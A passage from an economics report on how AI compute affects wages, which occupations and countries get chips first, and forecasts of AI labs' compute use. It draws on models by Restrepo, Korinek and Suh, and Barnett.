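The error matters a lot for when labour's share approaches zero, but it doesn't affect the conclusion that it does, because Restrepo compares human brains with a possible 10^54 FLOP/s in the distant future. In the model, labour's share can't exceed the human share of all computing power. That limit is 99.5% with 19 million AI workers and 3.5 billion human ones, and would be about 16% with a thousand times as many chips.

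### Gradual and abrupt change

Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour, and AI needs five units of compute to do an hour of accounting. If the software exists but compute costs $20 a unit, the AI costs $100 an hour and firms keep the accountant. When new chips lower the price to $10, the AI costs the same as the accountant and firms begin to switch. Replacing each accountant takes more compute, so firms can switch no faster than new chips arrive. Accounting wages fall slowly along with the price of compute, while accountants move to tasks that AI needs more compute to do.

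Now suppose the chips come before the software. Compute has already fallen to $1 a unit when a developer releases a model that can do accounting, so the AI does an hour's work for $5 from the first day. If accountants have no other task to move to, their wage drops from $50 to $5 an hour.

Restrepo calls the gradual case a compute-binding transition and the abrupt one an algorithm-binding transition, and expects the real path to combine them. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) agree that compute will limit some tasks and AI capability will limit others. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

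The speed of the transition also affects how many people lose work. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) simulated a sudden improvement in AI and found that paid working hours immediately fell by 4.6%. When the same improvement was spread over seven years, hours fell by only a quarter of a percent and recovered after about seven years, because there was time for growing firms and new products to provide other jobs.

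### Whether workers gain as a group

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less after AGI than they did before it. If they did, some could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as before. An efficient economy would already have made any such improvement, so total wages outside the zone must be at least as high as before AGI.

This works only if compute and labour are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and AI companies could outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to increase the supply of these resources. Thompson and colleagues also object that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation. People who already benefit from partial automation might still lose from full automation.

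The guarantee also covers only the total. An accountant whose wage falls to $5 gets no comfort from a surgeon whose wage has doubled.

### Harder tasks need more compute

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* estimates how much α might differ between tasks. It ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest to automate. Replacing one worker takes 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest tasks, a figure based on early programs that read printed characters, and 10^24 on the hardest. The requirement rises tenfold with each ninth of the ranking.

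*GATE* assumes that 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025, and that each dollar spent on chips bought 10^18 FLOP a year. The table shows how many workers all of that compute could replace if it did only one kind of task, and how much the chips needed to replace one worker would cost.

| Place in the ranking | FLOP per worker per year | Workers replaced | Chips for one worker |
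|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10^15 | 10 trillion | $0.001 |
| Halfway | 3×10^19 | 320 million | $32 |
| Three quarters | 6×10^21 | 1.8 million | $5,600 |
| Hardest | 10^24 | 10,000 | $1 million |

On these numbers, a shortage of chips protects wages only near the top of the ranking. Halfway up, $32 of chips would replace a worker, so people keep their jobs only as long as the software to do those jobs doesn't exist. Both ends of the range are rough guesses, and nobody knows where most jobs belong in the ranking.

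The figures also assume a model with enough training. In *GATE*, a model trained with a tenth of the computation a task requires can still do the task, but needs 100 times as much compute to run. If it would need more than 100,000 times as much, it can't do the task at all. Tasks also complement one another, so automating only those that need the least compute isn't the best use of it. For example, ten trillion systems that read characters would be worth little if nobody could act on what they read.

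Checking the AI's work adds another cost, which remains even if compute is free. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm uses AI only if compute and human review together cost less than doing the job by hand. If a worker earns $40 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check and correct an hour's worth of AI output, the review costs $10 and the firm can spend up to $30 on compute. If the price of compute doubles, the $30 buys half as much, so tasks that need more than that no longer qualify.

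Physical work may need especially large amounts of compute, because seeing, walking and handling objects can take enormous computation even though people find them easy (Moravec's paradox). *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people could therefore keep essential physical work for a long time, and that labour's share of income would stay above zero. This could last forever only if machines never became able to do the work or the compute stock stopped growing. Both possibilities contradict Restrepo's premises, so the paper gives more reason to expect his result later than to reject it.

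### The race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats compute as one form of capital, alongside factories, robots and power plants. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. In this model, automation lowers wages by pushing people into fewer tasks, while building more capital raises wages because human labor becomes the scarce part of production.

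People lose their scarcity premium when the automated share of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to this case, using the value from their simulations for how easily tasks substitute for one another. Output and wages both start at 1.

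| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages more than quadruple and then lose all of that gain, mostly between 80% and 91%. Rising wages early in automation are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

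When capital can grow too, the effect on wages depends on how fast automation happens. In a simulation where machines learn to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough new capital to make human work scarce again.

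Korinek and Suh also consider a shortage of compute, which delays the fall in wages in their scenario and makes chip owners rich for a while. A breakthrough suddenly lets machines do many new tasks, but no chips exist to run them. People keep doing the tasks, and the first chips earn as much as the workers they replace. As companies add chips, chip rents and wages fall together. Once chips have taken over all the new tasks, wages begin to rise again, but rents keep falling until chips earn no more than other capital. The rents of November 2026, far above the cost of providing the chips, would fit the early part of that path.

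### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that comparative advantage sets no lower limit on wages. A person can have a comparative advantage in some task and still earn too little to buy food. Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and about a two in three chance by 2125. He was broadly optimistic that people could live on investments, welfare or charity instead.

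Barnett's argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

**output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c**

The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market each one equals the share of income that goes to that input. AGI counts as extra labour because it can do anything a worker can. Land stands for everything that investment can't increase. If labour gets 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%, and technology stays the same, wages change as follows:

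| Growth in the number of workers, including AI | Capital stays the same | Capital grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | −60% | −21% |
| 1,000-fold | −94% | −50% |
| 1,000,000-fold | −99.6% | −75% |

The near-term danger is that AI workers multiply much faster than factories, roads and railways. If capital keeps pace, scarcity of land alone lowers wages slowly, at least while land earns only a tenth of income. A wage of $40 an hour would still be $10 after a millionfold expansion. Barnett's long-run case therefore needs either an enormous expansion or a larger role for land and energy than this example assumes. He does imagine such an expansion, with AI hardware competing with farms for land throughout the solar system.

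Critics objected that AI is a tool and should be counted as capital. In the same formula, wages double if capital grows tenfold and the number of workers stays the same. This is roughly what happened with earlier machines, which replaced some workers but made others more productive. The critics also expect people to keep jobs that require a licence or a human touch, to manage teams of AIs, and to get more of their income from what they own.

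Even if AI is capital, though, its effect on wages depends on whether it needs workers. A power loom raised the value of a weaver's time because someone had to run it, but a machine that runs without people competes with them. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines are ordinary capital, and they raise wages while enough tasks still need people, then lower them when too few do. The critics' point is strongest for the transition, which could last decades, while Barnett's applies to the period after it.

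### Two principles that predict opposite prices

*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) traces much of this disagreement to two rules that economists normally trust. One is that the economy has no fixed amount of work, so when the population grows, people find new things to do and labour stays valuable. If AGI is like a population of skilled workers, it will also keep finding valuable work, so chips will stay expensive and people can compete.

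The other rule is that mass production makes goods cheaper. When demand for socks rises, manufacturers build more factories, and the price falls again. If AGI is a manufactured product, its price will fall towards the cost of making it, and human wages will fall too. Byrnes guesses that AGI could work for well under 10 cents an hour. At November 2026 rents and 15% utilisation, that would require a brain estimate below 10^13 FLOP/s, although cheaper chips would allow a higher one.

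Prices can't stay both high and low. At any moment they depend on whether new uses or new chips are arriving faster. If both keep arriving very quickly, Byrnes expects the economy to grow by much more than 100% a year. That would contradict a third rule, that economies don't grow that fast, which is why he calls the problem a trilemma.

In 2026, chip rents rose while the price of a given level of AI performance fell. A worker competes with AI on the price of the finished work, so expensive chips don't protect a wage if better software cuts the compute needed for the job faster than chip rents rise.

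*From AGI to ASI* (2026) shows that if the cost of compute for a given workload fell fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. But more advanced AI might need much more compute, and rivals might spend the savings competing with each other. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use more of it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that falling prices will divide the labour market. Pay for work that is easy to measure will drop towards the cost of compute, while pay for work that is hard to measure will rise with the economy until someone finds a way to measure it.

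### The assumption that divides them

Smith, Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about what one more unit of compute is worth when the world already has a lot of it. Smith expects its value to keep rising, because a richer society will always find better uses for AI. In Restrepo's basic model, the value settles at a constant, so wages level off. In Barnett's long-run scenario, the value falls because land and energy run short and each extra AI worker adds less than the one before.

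Technology can move the answer towards Smith's. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, and finds that scarce compute should go to science first if the economy starts behind the scientific frontier. As knowledge grows, each worker and each unit of compute produces more. If research gets harder at a moderate rate (β = 2 in the model), a hundredfold increase in compute eventually makes technology ten times as productive. Wages then rise tenfold and output a thousandfold, so labour's share still shrinks.

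Fixed resources such as land push wages down as AI workers and machines multiply. In the example where land takes 10% of income, technology has to improve by 26% to keep wages level each time the numbers of AI workers and machines both grow tenfold. Barnett accepts that innovation could easily keep up for many years. But he doesn't think it can do so forever, since even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

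## Which occupations get the compute first

When chips are scarce, they tend to go to the customers who save the most money per hour of chip time. In an example Epoch AI gave in late 2025, an hour of debugging by a software engineer cost $50 to $100, while the tokens GPT-5 needed for a task of that length cost $1 to $10. Each dollar spent on the model therefore replaced $5 to $100 of pay.

The real saving is smaller, because the model sometimes fails and somebody has to check its work. A ranking rule can allow for both:

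**labour saved per dollar of compute = wage × (success rate × hours the task takes − hours of checking) ÷ cost of compute**

Suppose the engineer earns $75 an hour, the model succeeds 70% of the time, and checking takes 15 minutes. When the model fails, the engineer does the job by hand. On average the firm saves 0.7 hours of debugging and spends 0.25 hours on checking, so it gains 0.45 hours, worth about $34. If the tokens cost $10, each dollar of compute saves $3.40 of labour. Without failures or checks it would save $7.50.

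AI isn't worth using at any price if checking its work takes too long. Agents' Last Exam, a University of California, Berkeley test, covers more than 1,500 tasks from 55 desk professions. According to besthub.dev's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, GPT-5.5 passed 24% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.80 per attempt, and Claude Fable 5 passed 22% at $15.70. That works out to about $16 and $71 per task passed. At a 24% success rate, a firm loses time if checking takes more than 24% as long as doing the task, even if the compute is free.

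### Four occupations compared

The table applies the rule to tasks that take a person one hour, with 15 minutes of checking each.

| Occupation | Hourly wage | Compute per task | Success rate | Labour saved per task | Labour saved per $1 of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | $37 | $2 | 80% | $20 | $10.20 |
| Marketing manager | $80 | $5 | 60% | $28 | $5.60 |
| Software engineer | $75 | $10 | 70% | $34 | $3.40 |
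| Statistical assistant | $24 | $4 | 80% | $13 | $3.30 |

The engineer's wage is the middle of Epoch AI's range. The other wages come from the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. The editor's $2 is in line with what SemiAnalysis' analysts spent on tokens, which was $7 to $30 for eight hours of work. The marketing manager's figure is $5 because Anthropic found that conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks.

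The engineer's $10 is the top of Epoch AI's range, chosen because coding agents use many tokens. Quartz (2026) describes a Stanford study which found that agentic coding takes 1,000 times as many tokens as chat or ordinary reasoning about code. The statistical assistant's $4, the success rates and the checking times are guesses.

The editor gets compute before the engineer, despite earning half as much, because editing needs a fifth as much compute as programming. With $1,000 worth of chip time, a provider could save its customers $10,200 on editing or $3,400 on programming.

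Doubling the price of compute doesn't change this order, since it halves every figure in the last column. It does change how much a firm gains from each task after paying for the compute:

| Occupation | Net saving now | If compute costs twice as much | If it costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $24 | $14 | −$6 |
| Marketing manager | $23 | $18 | $8 |
| Editor | $18 | $16 | $12 |
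| Statistical assistant | $9 | $5 | −$3 |

The engineer drops from first place to third when the price doubles. If it quadruples, firms give programming and statistics back to people. A firm that can buy as many tokens as it likes looks at the net saving per task, while one that has hit a usage limit cares more about the saving per dollar of compute.

Checking time can matter more than the price of chips. If checking the engineer's task takes 30 minutes instead of 15, the net saving falls from $24 to $5, a bigger drop than doubling the price of compute would cause. Anthropic's staff have run into this problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their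 agents wrote.

The rule also leaves out the value of extra work. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson as agents spread. If agents help a company launch a product six months early, the earlier launch may be worth far more than the wages saved, so programming may belong higher in the table.

### Who used AI in 2026

Programming came first by a wide margin. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 4% of US employment but roughly 30% of Claude's use, according to Anthropic. Coding also gets better models. Opus, Anthropic's most capable model family, ran 54% of sessions in the coding agent Claude Code but only 10% of sessions in its general-use products. Coding's share of the compute is therefore probably larger than its share of conversations.

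Other uses are catching up. The Decoder reports that coding was still the top use in February 2026, at 35%, but the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of traffic on Claude's website, down from 24% three months earlier.

The table ranks editing ahead of programming, but that order depends on the assumption that a programming task uses $10 of compute. At $3 per task, near the middle of Epoch AI's range, each dollar of compute would save about $11 of an engineer's time, and programming would come first. Programmers can also check the work faster by running automated tests.

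Anthropic's data give some support to the idea that compute goes to expensive work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as conversations about tasks from the worst-paid third. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. Pharmacists may mostly ask short questions, which use few tokens but also replace little of their work.

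### Why some occupations use little AI

To see whether compute holds back an occupation, we can look at workers who don't pay for their tokens. OpenAI's engineers had moved most of their AI use to its coding agent, Codex, by December 2025. Its legal, finance and recruiting teams did so only around April 2026, according to OpenAI. All these teams worked for the same company, with the same chips, so a lack of compute is unlikely to explain the four-month delay. The other teams' use then grew quickly. By June, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month as in November.

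Compute limits people who want to run many agents at once. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 copies of Codex for a month and used 603 billion tokens, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. The $1.3 million bill works out to about $13,000 per agent, or $18 an hour if the agents ran nonstop. OpenAI covered it, but a small software firm paying its own bill would have to be sure that each agent did nearly as much useful work as another programmer.

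For many other jobs, the limit is what AI can do. Physical occupations barely appear in Anthropic's data. Desk workers who answered Anthropic's survey said that AI lacked judgement and knowledge of the context, and that it couldn't build trust or manage people. AI also fails more often at complex tasks. The Decoder notes that Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after counting Claude's errors on such tasks. But Claude already succeeds at a large part of the work in some jobs, such as data entry keyer and database architect, according to Anthropic.

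This limit may loosen soon. MIT researchers expect that by 2029 AI could do most of the tasks they studied to a minimally acceptable standard 80% to 95% of the time (ZDNET, *New MIT jobs report*, 2026).

Regulation matters most in licensed professions. A model may be able to spot a dangerous combination of drugs for a fraction of a cent, but a pharmacy still needs a licensed pharmacist. Lawyers are responsible for what they file in court, so they have to check a draft however cheap it was. In the ranking rule, these requirements add to the checking time, and cheaper compute doesn't reduce them.

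AI could already do much of the work in some offices but doesn't, probably mainly because companies have been slow to adopt it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI at work, describes companies where a 2023 policy still bans AI unless an internal council approves each use. Getting a hearing can take five to seven months, according to Valence, a company that sells AI coaching to businesses. Some employees hide their AI use because they fear being punished or showing their employer that it needs fewer people.

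Even companies that use AI heavily have to redesign jobs before they get most of the benefit. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. The interviews leave out companies that use no AI or only a competitor's, so they can't show how common these changes are.

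### Mollick's argument about scarce compute

Mollick has also argued that a shortage of compute will slow AI's effect on jobs. *The Compute Crunch* (Smith, 2026), an AI-written summary of Mollick's argument from March, explains why. Agents need far more compute than chatbots, which makes them expensive, so companies will use them for valuable work such as programming. People will keep many other jobs because they cost less than agents. *Compute Shortage to Split AI Market* (gentic.news) reports that in May Mollick expected the market to split between expensive agents for rich companies and ever cheaper chatbots for everyone else.

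These estimates partly support Mollick. The chips running in September 2026 could supply as many working hours as about 3% to 16% of the world's knowledge workers. If every employer had wanted agents for all its office work, prices would have had to rise until most employers decided not to buy that much.

Prices never rose that far, because few employers tried. In the table above, compute would have to become ten times as expensive before a person could do the editing for less. A low wage alone doesn't make AI uneconomic, because AI can be cheaper than even a badly paid worker if the task needs few tokens. This is a reason to doubt the claim in Smith's summary that AI costs too much for many routine office tasks.

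A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, similarly objects that compute will limit automation only if many extremely valuable tasks need an enormous amount of it. The post predicts that most desk jobs won't need that much, and that the cost of any given task will keep falling. That is a reasonable conclusion from current prices, but those prices reflect a market in which most companies have barely started to use agents. If adoption grew faster than the supply of chips, even cheap tasks would have to compete with more valuable ones for chip time.

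The disagreement depends on how much compute ordinary work needs. If a worker earns $40 an hour, and the AI succeeds 80% of the time and its work takes 15 minutes to check, using AI saves money when the compute costs less than $22 per task. Simple office work needs $2 of compute an hour, far below that limit. But agents at OpenAI used about $24 of compute for each hour they ran, at customer prices. If most jobs need that much, Mollick is right about them even at today's prices.

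In 2026, a shortage of compute mostly slowed programmers and other heavy users of agents. It probably had little effect on most other occupations, where companies hadn't tried agents yet or the agents weren't good enough. The shortage may not last. Li and Bye doubt that customers will want all the work that the chips produced through 2027 could do.

### AI research as a rival use

AI companies also compete with their own customers for chips. A company can sell an hour of chip time to a law firm or use it to develop its next model. Selling brings in money immediately, while a better model may bring in more later.

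By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was spending $600 a day on inference, enough to pay an engineer for eight hours at $75 an hour. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Both figures use customer prices, which include profit, so serving the tokens costs OpenAI less. But when OpenAI has to turn customers away, each token its researchers use costs it the full price in lost sales.

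Research also needs chips for experiments, because testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model with it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that this limits how many AI researchers a lab should run. If they use 10% of the research compute, only 90% remains for experiments, which then have to be 11% more useful on average to make up for the loss (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). The article concludes that the lab should run no copies of the AI if its ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers.

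That conclusion is too strong for today's agents, because they do much more than suggest ideas. At OpenAI they mostly write code, fix broken experiments and monitor training runs, while people still decide what to study. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more compute than before, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

When a lab has spare chips, it may use them to train other models before it serves more customers. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed compute went to the same kind of training on other models. Customers got little of it in the short run, though they might have received more if the restrictions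 had lasted for months.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI companies might automate their own research within a few years. In a supplement to it, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted how the leading company would divide its chips in 2027:

- 35% for research experiments
- 20% for generating synthetic training data
- about 20% for training runs
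- about 20% for serving customers
- 5% to 10% for running AI researchers

Dean expected the last share, 6% of the company's compute, to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. This forecast assumes large improvements in software as well as more chips.

Some of the forecast can already be compared with later data:

| | Forecast from April 2025 | Later estimate |
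|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
| World's AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 42 million sold by September |
| Leading company's share of world compute | 15–20% by the end of 2027 | OpenAI: 11–15% at the end of 2025 |
| Share serving customers | About 20% in 2027 | OpenAI: about half in 2025; Anthropic: under a third in early 2026 |

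The forecast for the world's chips was slightly too low. The forecast for how companies split their compute is harder to judge, because it depends on the fast progress in the scenario and no company has published a full breakdown. Anthropic's split already fits the direction of the forecast, but OpenAI would have to change its 2025 split a lot to match it.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on the share of compute used to run AI researchers. Suppose the average researcher used $3,000 of inference a day in August, between the median and the 90th percentile, and half of the listed price was profit. OpenAI's cloud bill was $16.3 billion in 2025. Its compute spending has been tripling each year, and at that rate the 2026 bill would be about $49 billion.

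- 1,000 researchers × $3,000 × 365 days ≈ $1.1 billion a year at listed prices
- $1.1 billion ÷ 2 ≈ $550 million in actual costs
- $550 million ÷ $49 billion ≈ 1%

Each thousand researchers would thus use about 1% of OpenAI's compute. The leading labs together employed about 10,000 people in late 2025, so OpenAI's researchers probably used no more than a few per cent of its compute in total. This is below Dean's 5% to 10%, but spending was growing fast, and one or two more doublings could have closed the gap.

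The median researcher's spending doubled every 26 days on average between late March and mid-August, but the growth was uneven. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI's chart shows spending rising to about $150 by June, staying flat into July and then climbing steeply to $600. He guesses that the jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, spending may rise in steps as new models arrive.

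If the median doubled every month, it would have reached $4,800 a day by mid-November. OpenAI's published series ends in August, so people outside the company can't tell whether it did.

### Valuable uses that can't pay

The ranking rule counts only wages that employers already pay. If a tenant facing eviction can't afford a lawyer, an AI that prepares the tenant's defence replaces no paid work, so the rule values it at zero. The help might be worth thousands of dollars to the tenant, but if the tenant can pay only $1 and a marketing firm offers $10 for the same chip time, the firm gets it.

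Research that benefits everyone has a similar problem. Restrepo suggests in Fortune (2026) that compute may go to work such as reducing existential risks, defending against asteroids or mastering fusion energy. A company can sell fusion power, but it can't limit protection from asteroids to paying customers, so research like asteroid defense will probably get enough chips only if governments or donors buy them.

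Falling prices help with the first problem. If they keep falling 13-fold a year, legal help that costs $13 today will cost $1 in a year. That is too late for a tenant whose hearing is next week. New abilities will also still reach the richest customers first.

Free versions of chatbots are the most common way to serve people who can't pay. They usually come with tight limits or smaller models, and when chips are scarce, companies have a reason to cut free service first. Another approach is to set chips aside. Since 2024 the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computing power that companies and government agencies contribute.

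Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that everyone could receive a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or give away. Many poorer people would probably sell their shares, and the compute would end up with the companies that would have bought it anyway. The sellers would at least have the money, which the tenant could use to pay for legal help. Banning sales would keep more of the compute with individuals, but some would go to waste because not everyone needs the same amount.

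## Which countries get the compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs records and from data on domestic production, so China's share includes the chips it makes itself. Suppose the 30 million H100e running in September 2026 are spread the same way. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain they could run about 19 million full-time workers, which the table divides by location:

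| | H100e running | People per H100e | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21.6 million | 16 | 14 million |
| China | 3.0 million | 470 | 1.9 million |
| All other countries | 5.4 million | 1,200 | 3.4 million |

The United States has about 75 times as much AI compute per person as the countries in the last row.

### Rich and poor countries

That last row puts Germany and Japan together with Chad. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* separates countries by income, but it has to rely on broader measures than AI chips:

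| Measure | United States | All high-income countries | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure internet servers, 2024 | 50% | 91% | 9% |
| The 500 fastest listed supercomputers, June 2025 | 35% | 86% | 14% |
| Capacity of those supercomputers | about 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Capacity of co-location data centres, June 2025 | nearly 40% | 77% | 23% |

The United States has 200 times as many secure servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a low-income one. Secure servers include any machine that runs an encrypted website, so their number shows how much online business a country does rather than how much AI it can run.

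The supercomputer list covers machines whose owners submit a test result. Many belong to universities and weather services, and most large AI companies don't submit results. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 1% of the listed capacity and 48% of the world's population.

Co-location data centres rent space to other companies for their computers. Poorer countries do best when compute is measured by the capacity of these centres, but low-income countries still have less than 0.1% of the total. Capacity is counted in megawatts, so a megawatt of old web servers counts the same as a megawatt of new Nvidia chips. The measure also leaves out the data centres that cloud companies build for themselves, which hold much of America's AI compute.

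### Four figures for China

Published figures for China's share of AI compute range from 5% to about 12%, mostly because they measure different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of the 20 million H100e sold by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This figure excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 raises the share to about 8%.

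The 10% figure covers chips located in China, whoever owns them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates that these companies can use about an eighth of the world's compute, or 2.5 million H100e.

An older estimate, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave China 15% and the United States 75%. It covered only known large clusters, so the difference between that 15% and the newer 10% doesn't prove that China's share fell.

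### Chips in one country, users in another

A lawyer in Warsaw can use AI running in a Virginia data centre to review a contract. The United States accounts for about 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, according to the World Bank. Distance matters for live speech or controlling a robot because every signal has to travel there and back, but it makes no practical difference to an agent that works on a program for ten minutes.

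The model's developer may be in yet another country. Bresnick (2026) argues in a Fortune commentary, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, that America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. A bank in Brazil could run a Chinese model on an American company's chips in Chile.

Microsoft estimates how many people use AI in each country. Its figure is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and a summary by IT-Online give these results:

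| | Share of people aged 15–64 who used AI |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 42.2% |
| South Korea | 37.1% |
| United States | 31.3% |
| Poland | 31.0% |
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| World | 17.8% |

The United States ranks only 21st, yet 72% of the compute is located there. Americans make up about 7% of AI users, assuming the same share of people are of working age in the United States as in the rest of the world.

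But this measure counts someone who asked one question in three months the same as a programmer who ran ten agents every day. American companies probably use far more than 7% of the world's tokens, and American labs also use many of the chips for research. Other high-income countries bought 84% of US cloud exports in 2023, and low-income countries bought almost nothing.

Use is lower in poorer countries too, and the gap is growing. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* puts the share using AI at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found a strong correlation between use and GDP. The method takes anonymised data on the use of Microsoft's products and adjusts it for each country's devices and internet access. The results are probably least reliable where most people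 go online by phone, because Microsoft has less data on what they do.

### The same token bill against three wages

Tokens cost about the same everywhere, but labour doesn't. Suppose an hour of a programmer's time costs $75 in the United States, $25 in Poland and $10 in India. (The Polish and Indian wages are round numbers chosen for the example.) The debugging task from the comparison of occupations costs $10 of tokens and, after failures and checking, saves an average of 0.45 hours of work:

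| | United States | Poland | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $75 | $25 | $10 |
| Labour saved per task | $33.75 | $11.25 | $4.50 |
| Token bill | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Net saving | $23.75 | $1.25 | −$5.50 |
| Labour saved per $1 of compute | $3.40 | $1.10 | $0.45 |

The American firm gains a lot, the Polish firm barely gains, and the Indian firm is better off leaving the job to its programmer. If a chip shortage raises the token bill to $12, the Polish firm is also better off using its programmer. The American firm keeps buying until the bill reaches almost $34.

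If the token bill falls to $3 instead, the Indian firm saves $1.50 per task. It would break even at $4.50. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year, and at that rate a $10 task would reach $4.50 in about four months. Low wages therefore mainly delay the use of a given model rather than prevent it. Indian firms would still be the last to get each new model, because new models start out expensive.

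This may explain why Poland has almost the same share of AI users as the United States. Asking a chatbot a few questions costs so little that it is worth the money at both Polish and American wages. Wages matter much more for agents that use $10 of compute an hour.

Whether AI is worth buying for a task depends on the wage the buyer would otherwise pay, and the buyer may live in a different country from the worker. An American company that already sends its debugging to India for $20 an hour would save only $9 of labour per task, so it has no reason to pay $10 for tokens. Once the tokens cost less than $9, AI replaces the work done in India.

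Time zones help Asia a little. A nine-to-five working day in India runs from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. in New York in winter. Chips that serve American offices during the day are less busy then, so providers gain from selling the spare capacity at low prices. But research and overnight agents may use that capacity instead.

### When the alternative is no service

The order can reverse in places where AI would provide a service that nobody provides now. Suppose a model can handle a medical consultation for 50 cents of compute. In an American clinic, a doctor who earns $120 an hour still has to see the patient and check the model's advice, so the model saves three minutes of the doctor's time. That time is worth $6, or $12 for each dollar of compute.

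In a village without a doctor, a patient may have to spend $10 on bus fares and lost pay to see one. If the model makes the trip unnecessary in 70% of cases, it saves an average of $7 per patient, or $14 per dollar of compute. The village now ranks slightly ahead of the clinic, even without counting the benefit to patients who would otherwise have gone untreated rather than make the trip. The same reasoning applies to a school that can't find a mathematics teacher.

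These numbers are invented, and the comparison holds only if the model is good enough to use unsupervised. The village saves more partly because nobody checks the model's advice, which also means nobody would catch a dangerous mistake.

Many villagers could pay for a 50-cent consultation themselves. A missing phone or internet connection, or a model that works poorly in their language, is more likely to stop them. Japan had one of the largest increases in AI use in early 2026, and Microsoft links part of that increase to models getting better at other languages.

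### Why cheap electricity doesn't attract many chips

Cheap power gives a country only a limited cost advantage in producing compute, because hardware is the largest expense and has a world price. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, used a trade model of 85 countries and found that the cost of producing compute differed by only 12% to 20% between them.

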